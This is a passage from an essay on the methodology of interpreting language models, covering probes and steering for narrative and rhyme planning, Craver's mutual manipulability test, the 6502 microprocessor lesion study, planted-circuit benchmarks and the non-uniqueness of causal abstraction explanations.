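In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for information about events instead of words. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. At the end of each event, the researchers used probes to predict the labels of later events.

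In all four models, the probes beat a constant guess for at least the next four events. This doesn't establish long-range planning, because a reader could also guess from the text that a story about two quarrelling sisters will soon contain another change in their relationship. Jung and colleagues therefore trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far, without access to the model's activations. The probes reliably beat both main text predictors only for the next event, and better text predictors might narrow that advantage.

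The team then steered along a probe's direction for events that change relationships, at every token of the story, in 100 stories per condition. In OLMo-3.1-32B, fairly strong steering raised the average share of such events by 17 percentage points, and equally strong steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. In a smaller pilot with Gemma-4-31B, where the probes had performed best, strong steering in either direction lowered the share and often ruined the text.

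The OLMo result shows that the direction can influence what the model writes about, but not that the model had planned the next event, because constant steering may just make every sentence more about relationships. Jung and colleagues likewise caution that their experiment cannot show that the state at the end of one event determines the next. They suggest that the models may carry broad constraints on what can plausibly follow, without a fixed sequence of events.

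### What a claim of planning needs

Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan. To support a claim of planning, researchers therefore need at least to compare the probe's predictions with what can be predicted from the existing text, and then to intervene. Intervening at the line break tests whether the model has already prepared something for the next line, whereas changing the last word of the first line may only change which word the model has to rhyme with.

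| Model | Is the rhyme readable at the line break? | Does changing the line break change the rhyme? | Do the earlier words fit the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in about half of the poems | Yes | Yes, in the published examples |
| Gemma2 9B | Not probed | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | No | Not tested |

(The last column uses the test by Maar and colleagues for the Gemma and Qwen3 models.)

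Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model in the table with good evidence that it sometimes chooses a particular word before it starts the line. In the two Gemma models, the main experiments changed the rhyme sound and counted any word with that sound as a success. This supports the claim that these models prepare a sound at the line break, but they might choose the word itself much later. In Qwen3-32B, the rhyme influences the line as the model writes it, but there is no good evidence that the model prepares it at the line break. For Llama-3.1-70B, the evidence shows only that the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line. Researchers using only probes would have put Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B in the same class as Gemma-3-27B, much as recordings alone would have made LIP look more important than MT for judging motion.

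Injecting a different rhyme also cannot show how much a model relies on the rhyme it planned. To test that, researchers would have to remove the planned rhyme from the line break without replacing it, and check whether the words before the rhyme still lead up to it. They would have to do this both with the last word before the break available and with attention to that word blocked, because otherwise the model could use it to work out the rhyme again, which would hide the effect of the removal.

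## Whether combining the methods is enough

The best evidence of planning in a language model came from combining several kinds of experiment. The philosopher Carl Craver made a general case for combining methods in 2002, when he argued that the different experimental strategies in memory research reinforce one another. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, he proposed a test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism, which he called mutual manipulability.

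### Craver's rule

On Craver's rule, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if three conditions hold:

- It is a part of the system that shows the behaviour.
- Some change to what the part does changes the behaviour.
- Some change to the behaviour changes what the part does.

Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate this in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. A sensory neuron called ALML responds to the touch. A researcher can destroy ALML and see whether the worm still retreats, or stimulate it with current and see whether the worm retreats without a touch. These lesion and stimulation experiments supply the direction of the rule that goes from the part to the behaviour. For the other direction, from the behaviour to the part, she taps the worm's head and records from ALML while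 the worm retreats.

People often describe recording as merely correlational, which Craver and colleagues call a half-truth because the experimenter intervenes when she taps the worm. She learns both that the tap drives the neuron and that the neuron is active during the retreat.

The rule is also meant to exclude things that only accompany a behaviour. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which rises during mental tasks. Craver rules it out as a component because preventing the rise would not stop anyone from doing the task. But elsewhere he says that a part is irrelevant if manipulating it doesn't change the behaviour and manipulating the behaviour doesn't change the part. Doing the task does change the blood flow, so under that wording the rule doesn't settle whether blood flow is a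 component.

### Why critics found the rule incoherent

Craver took his idea of a change from the philosopher James Woodward, who explains causation in terms of ideal interventions. An ideal intervention on X to test whether X affects Y may change Y only through X. For example, to find out whether a barometer's needle affects the weather, a researcher has to move the needle by hand. Waiting for the air pressure to fall wouldn't work, because air pressure affects the needle and the weather separately.

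In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to test its effect on its own parts. Their example is the plant Mimosa, which folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses. The folding cannot change unless at least one of the processes that make it up changes too.

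A touch could then affect both the folding and a cell in three ways. It could change the folding, which changes the cell, or change the cell, which changes the folding. In both cases a whole and its own part would be cause and effect, which most philosophers of mechanism, including Craver, reject. Or the touch could affect each separately, as air pressure affects the needle and the weather, but then it is not an ideal intervention on the folding. The argument applies to every mechanism, so if the rule is a definition, the argument implies that no mechanism has any components.

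The philosopher Bert Leuridan avoids this conclusion by accepting that wholes and parts cause each other. Mechanisms then contain causal loops whose causes and effects overlap in space and time, which is not how causes usually work. Woodward later relaxed his definitions for such cases, but Baumgartner and Gebharter show that Craver's rule then implies both that a part causes the whole and that it doesn't. They suggest requiring an effect to come strictly later than its cause, and looking for an additional sign that something is a component. If interventions on the whole always turn out to also change some of its parts directly, the best explanation is that those parts make up the whole.

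Craver and colleagues reply that the rule described evidence sufficient to show that something is a component, and was never a definition. But they accept that its wording needed repair, because tapping a worm's head does not really intervene on the retreat as a whole.

### The 2021 revision

In the revised version, a behaviour is a process that runs from an input to an output. For the worm, the input is the tap and the output is the backward movement. Three experimental results, together with a fourth condition, are sufficient to show that a part belongs to the mechanism:

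1. When the researcher provides the input while inhibiting the part, the output changes or fails to appear.
2. When she stimulates the part, the output appears.
3. When she provides the input and the output follows, the part becomes active too.
4. The part's activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and in an overlapping range.

In these experiments, the researcher acts at one point in a causal chain and measures at a later one, as in any ordinary causal experiment. This doesn't require intervening on a whole. A part that passes these tests lies causally between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues now say that this is what it means to be a component.

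They added the matching condition because a researcher might otherwise combine results about different activities. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and the worm turns when she drives the neuron with a steady 80 pulses per second. She may call both "activation", but she has not shown that the bursts make the worm turn. The size of the change matters too. Brushing the head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but no amount of gentle brushing will kill it.

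This condition addresses a weakness of both electrodes and steering vectors, which can produce activity that the system never produces by itself. But it is hard to apply, and Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind. Area MT meets the other three conditions for judging the motion of random dots, but electrical current makes its neurons fire together in a way that moving dots do not. Whether the two kinds of activity are similar enough is a matter of judgement.

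Some genuine components cannot pass. Removing one of a person's two kidneys usually has no effect, because either kidney can keep the concentration of the blood plasma steady. A bicycle is useless without its bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, but stimulating the bracket cannot make the bicycle move, and the bracket does not change when someone pedals. In the invented five-part circuit, A resembles a kidney and P resembles the bracket, so none of the five parts would pass. A researcher should therefore not treat a failure as evidence that a part is irrelevant.

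Baumgartner and Casini think this gives up too much. Craver wanted to distinguish good explanations, which mention all and only the relevant components, from bad ones, and a test that never excludes anything can't make that distinction. They also argue that the new account no longer describes a special kind of explanation. Tapping the worm changes the input, but the behaviour to be explained is the relation between tap and retreat. Changing that relation would require something like rewiring the worm's nervous system, and the revised test doesn't involve such a change.

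Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining classic experiments on the action potential. She argues that experiments which satisfy the revised test establish causal mediation, meaning that an input affects an output through something in between, and that calling the thing in between a constituent adds nothing. In her view, mechanistic explanations are powerful because researchers have good methods for studying complicated causal structures at several scales, not because they have discovered a relation other than causation.

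This reduction matters little to someone planning an experiment, because the same lesions, currents and recordings are informative whether the conclusion is about constitution or mediation. But it makes it easier to see how little a pass establishes. A plain wire between a switch and a lamp meets every condition, since cutting it keeps the lamp dark, putting current into it lights the lamp, and closing the switch puts the same current through it. An amplifier or a filter in the same place would also pass. The combined test can therefore show that a part is on the path from input to output, but not what operation the part performs there.

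### A chip with a known design

One way to find out how much the methods recover is to apply them to a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Another team had dissolved the packaging of such a chip, photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) were connected. The reconstruction was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games while producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire.

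Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. A block called the arithmetic logic unit does the adding. It contains one-bit adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether methods from neuroscience would lead a researcher towards a description like this.

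They used three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. A researcher who followed the usual logic might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong if removing it stopped only that game.

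She would be wrong, because the transistors carry out simple steps such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game. A transistor might matter only when an addition carries a 1 into the fourth column. If Donkey Kong needs such a sum while starting and the other two games do not, removing the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. The result depends on which sums the games happen to need, and would probably not generalize to a fourth game.

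Jonas and Kording also recorded from the chip. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors had clear tuning curves, much like neurons in the visual cortex. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the transistors they chose as examples were not directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and what the chip is doing change from one stage of a game to another.

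Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. When the researchers summarized the activity of all the transistors as a few components, some matched the clock signal, which keeps the chip's steps in time, and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Both signals are important, but finding them does not explain how the chip adds two numbers. The complete wiring diagram was not enough either. An algorithm used it to sort the transistors into types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

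However, Jonas and Kording did not drive transistors from outside, remove them in pairs, copy the state of a register from one run into another, or write programs to isolate one operation. Their study is therefore strong evidence against relying on single lesions and large recordings, but it does not test all three methods together. Jonas writes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that the aim was to highlight the gaps in understanding that result from applying current analytic techniques to large datasets from computing systems.

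A researcher could run a more successful experiment by having the chip add 2 and 3, then 2 and 4, and copying one register's contents from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 5 to 6, she would have good evidence that this register supplied the second number. However, she would have to suspect beforehand that the chip adds numbers and that this group of transistors stores one of them.

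### Objections to the chip study

Transistors may be the wrong parts to remove. An engineer explains the chip mainly in terms of registers and adders, and a neuroscientist would seldom expect to understand a brain by removing one cell at a time. Jonas and Kording agree that larger lesions might roughly separate functions. Removing the whole graphics chip, for example, would show that it has to do with the picture. They don't count this as understanding, because knowing where something happens is only a first step towards knowing how.

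Larger parts are also harder to choose in a brain than in a chip. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how a researcher might work out the function of each module in a chip and combine the results with the wiring diagram. Nobody knows what a brain's modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy as a chip's do. This weakens the objection as a defence of neuroscience, since the chip's correct parts are obvious only to people who already know its design.

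Games are also poor behaviours for this purpose. Starting a game uses many of the chip's operations at once, and Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation. They reply that behaviours in neuroscience have the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement. Their reply is fair for many experiments, but less so for the best ones, such as the random-dot task.

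A related problem is that the chip is a general-purpose machine. It plays Donkey Kong rather than Pitfall because of the program it reads from memory, so no lesion of the processor could have located either game. An animal's skills depend much more on how its brain is wired. Asking which transistors are for Donkey Kong was therefore less reasonable than asking which brain areas are for judging motion.

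Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier, more redundant and more robust than chips. They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, deterministic and completely accessible, with only one type of transistor. This seems right for recording. The chip's lack of redundancy helps lesion studies in one way, because nothing compensates for a lost transistor, but it also meant that in almost half the cases the whole machine failed. We can learn very little from a total failure about what the lost part did, whereas a patient's or an animal's partial errors can be informative.

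### Transformers with a planted circuit

A language model is a more relevant test case than a chip for people who study language models, but nobody knows its design. Researchers can get around this by building transformers whose design they choose. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) described a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs do tasks such as counting how often each token occurs or sorting a list. Since the researcher wrote the program, she knows which attention heads and MLP blocks carry out each step and can check whether a method finds them.

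Compiled networks differ from trained ones because the compiler gives each variable its own place in the residual stream and leaves unneeded parts empty. A method could succeed on a compiled network and fail on one that learned its task from data. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic in *InterpBench*. They trained transformers to solve a task while also training their internal parts to play the roles in a chosen algorithm. When they copied a part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, the output had to change as it would in the algorithm. Parts outside the planted circuit had to have no effect on the output.

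This produces weights that look more like those of an ordinary network, and it works for larger circuits, including one for the task with the two names. But it may favour some of the methods under test. The researchers use patching to plant the circuit, so a method based on patching should find it more easily than one that formed by itself. The training also discourages the backup and opposition between parts that make real models difficult to study.

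Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared many methods in *MIB*, a benchmark that includes an InterpBench model alongside ordinary language models. The best methods for finding circuits were variants of attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at finding where a network stores a particular variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

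These scores are useful for choosing between methods, but they don't give the probability that a published circuit is correct. The ordinary models have no known design to compare with, so the benchmark scores a circuit mainly by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Finding the right heads in a planted circuit also doesn't show what those heads compute. For example, a researcher could identify every correct connection in a sorting network without realizing that it sorts.

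### Testing a whole algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction deals with this problem by requiring the researcher to state the algorithm first and then give an alignment map, which specifies where the network stores each variable. To test the algorithm and the map together, she patches the activation for one variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. She predicts that the network's output will equal the algorithm's output on the base input when the same variable is set to its value from the source input.

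Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes S, the sum of the first two. The base input is (1, 2, 3), and the source input is (4, 5, 7), for which S is 9. If she copies the activation for S from the source run into the base run, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Merely changing the answer from the original 6 isn't enough. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

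A high accuracy is better evidence about operations than a drop in performance after an ablation, because the test checks the result against a claim about what the copied value means. If only one algorithm passed this test for any given network, there would be a good case that combining the methods is enough.

### Many algorithms that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed that many explanations can fit the same network. They trained small networks on logical functions of a few inputs so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. One common strategy they followed was to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other was to start with an algorithm and search for the places in the network that implement it.

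Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits in the same network could reproduce the network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the interchange test on the same network, and a single algorithm could pass with its variables in different parts of the network.

An invented network shows how this can happen. It receives three bits, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its middle layer has three units that simply copy the bits, and the output unit does the rest in one step. Two researchers propose different algorithms:

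- The first researcher thinks that the network computes M, which is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and then combines M with c. She stores M in the units for a and b.
- The second thinks that it computes N, which is 1 if exactly one of b and c is 1, and then combines N with a. He stores N in the units for b and c.

If the base input is (1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 1), M and N are both 0 in the source run. Combining M with the base value c = 0 predicts an output of 0. Copying the units for a and b gives the network (1, 1, 0), and its output is 0. Combining N with the base value a = 1 predicts an output of 1. Copying the units for b and c gives (1, 1, 1), and the output is 1. Both algorithms also pass for every other pair of inputs, although the middle layer computes neither M nor N.

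A probe would help here, because it reads the value of a perfectly from the units for a and b. That would be impossible if those units contained only M, so the first researcher would learn that the bits are still separate at this layer. Adding a recording to the intervention therefore exposes a mistake that the intervention alone would not. But the recording doesn't show how the output unit combines the three bits, and a network with more layers would give researchers more places to make the same mistake.

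Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network might be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Both algorithms in the example predict the effect of their own swaps perfectly. But if the aim is to know which operation a part performs, the two researchers can't both be right, and passing the test doesn't help them settle their disagreement.

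### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem with the alignment map. Researchers usually require the map to be linear, so that a variable corresponds to one or more directions in an activation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this requirement. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions every network can be aligned with every algorithm.

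In a swap, the map translates an activation into the algorithm's variables, the researcher replaces one of them, and the map translates the result back into an activation. A flexible enough map can produce whichever activation makes the network give the predicted answer. The test then succeeds because of the map, much as a powerful probe can succeed by working out an answer that the network never computed.

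Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice by training flexible maps to align untrained language models, with random weights, to an algorithm for the two-names task. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, although the models could not do the task.

Allowing only linear maps rules out the most extreme cases, but the restriction needs a justification. It is reasonable if networks store variables as directions. If some networks store a variable in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and researchers have no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow. As a practical safeguard, they can try the same kind of map on an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues did. If it succeeds there too, the result on the trained network isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Hewitt and Liang used random tags with probes for the same purpose.

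### From causal relevance to causal role

The results on the wire, the chip and the three bits all show that passing a fixed set of tests doesn't identify an operation. Hu and colleagues propose a logic of inference centred on this problem. They distinguish a part's causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the computation it contributes). Ablation, patching and steering can each establish relevance while leaving several roles possible.

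To identify a part's role and not just its relevance, they recommend that researchers name the operation the part might perform and work out what else would have to be true if it did. This includes where and when the effect of an intervention should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same. For the piece of wire, a researcher could compare "it passes the current on" with "it amplifies the current" by feeding in a weak current and measuring the output. Cutting the wire again would not distinguish the two, because the lamp would go dark under either hypothesis.

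Four other principles surround this one:

- Researchers should treat the choice of part as a hypothesis, since it may be the wrong unit, as a transistor was for the games.
- They should check whether the network uses the information that they can read from it.
- Once they have roles for several parts, they should test how the roles depend on one another, for instance by disturbing two parts together.
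- They should look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and return to the choice of part if the answer is unexpected.

All of these depend on how researchers measure them, so Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to check how much of a result comes from the method. In activation patching, for example, the result can depend on the choice of corruption.

The principle about what stays the same partly answers the problem of non-uniqueness. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively consistent across training and model size, even when different heads carried it out. They also cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, in which individual features changed between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. In such cases, disagreement about individual parts may matter less, because the stable explanation is at a higher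 level. But a stable explanation can still be wrong. Both algorithms for the three bits would pass in every network with the same middle layer, however many times someone trained it.

The proposal is a short position paper with no new experiments, so it is not yet known whether researchers who follow it make fewer mistakes. Planted circuits would be a good test. One group could follow the principles while another used the same methods without them, and both would have to say which parts matter and what each part computes.

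Even a careful researcher can compare only the operations that someone has thought of. The mouse experiments that silenced a frontal area on one or both sides were informative because the researchers had three possible arrangements to choose from. In the three-bit example, someone who considered only M and N could run many swaps without suspecting that the network computes neither.
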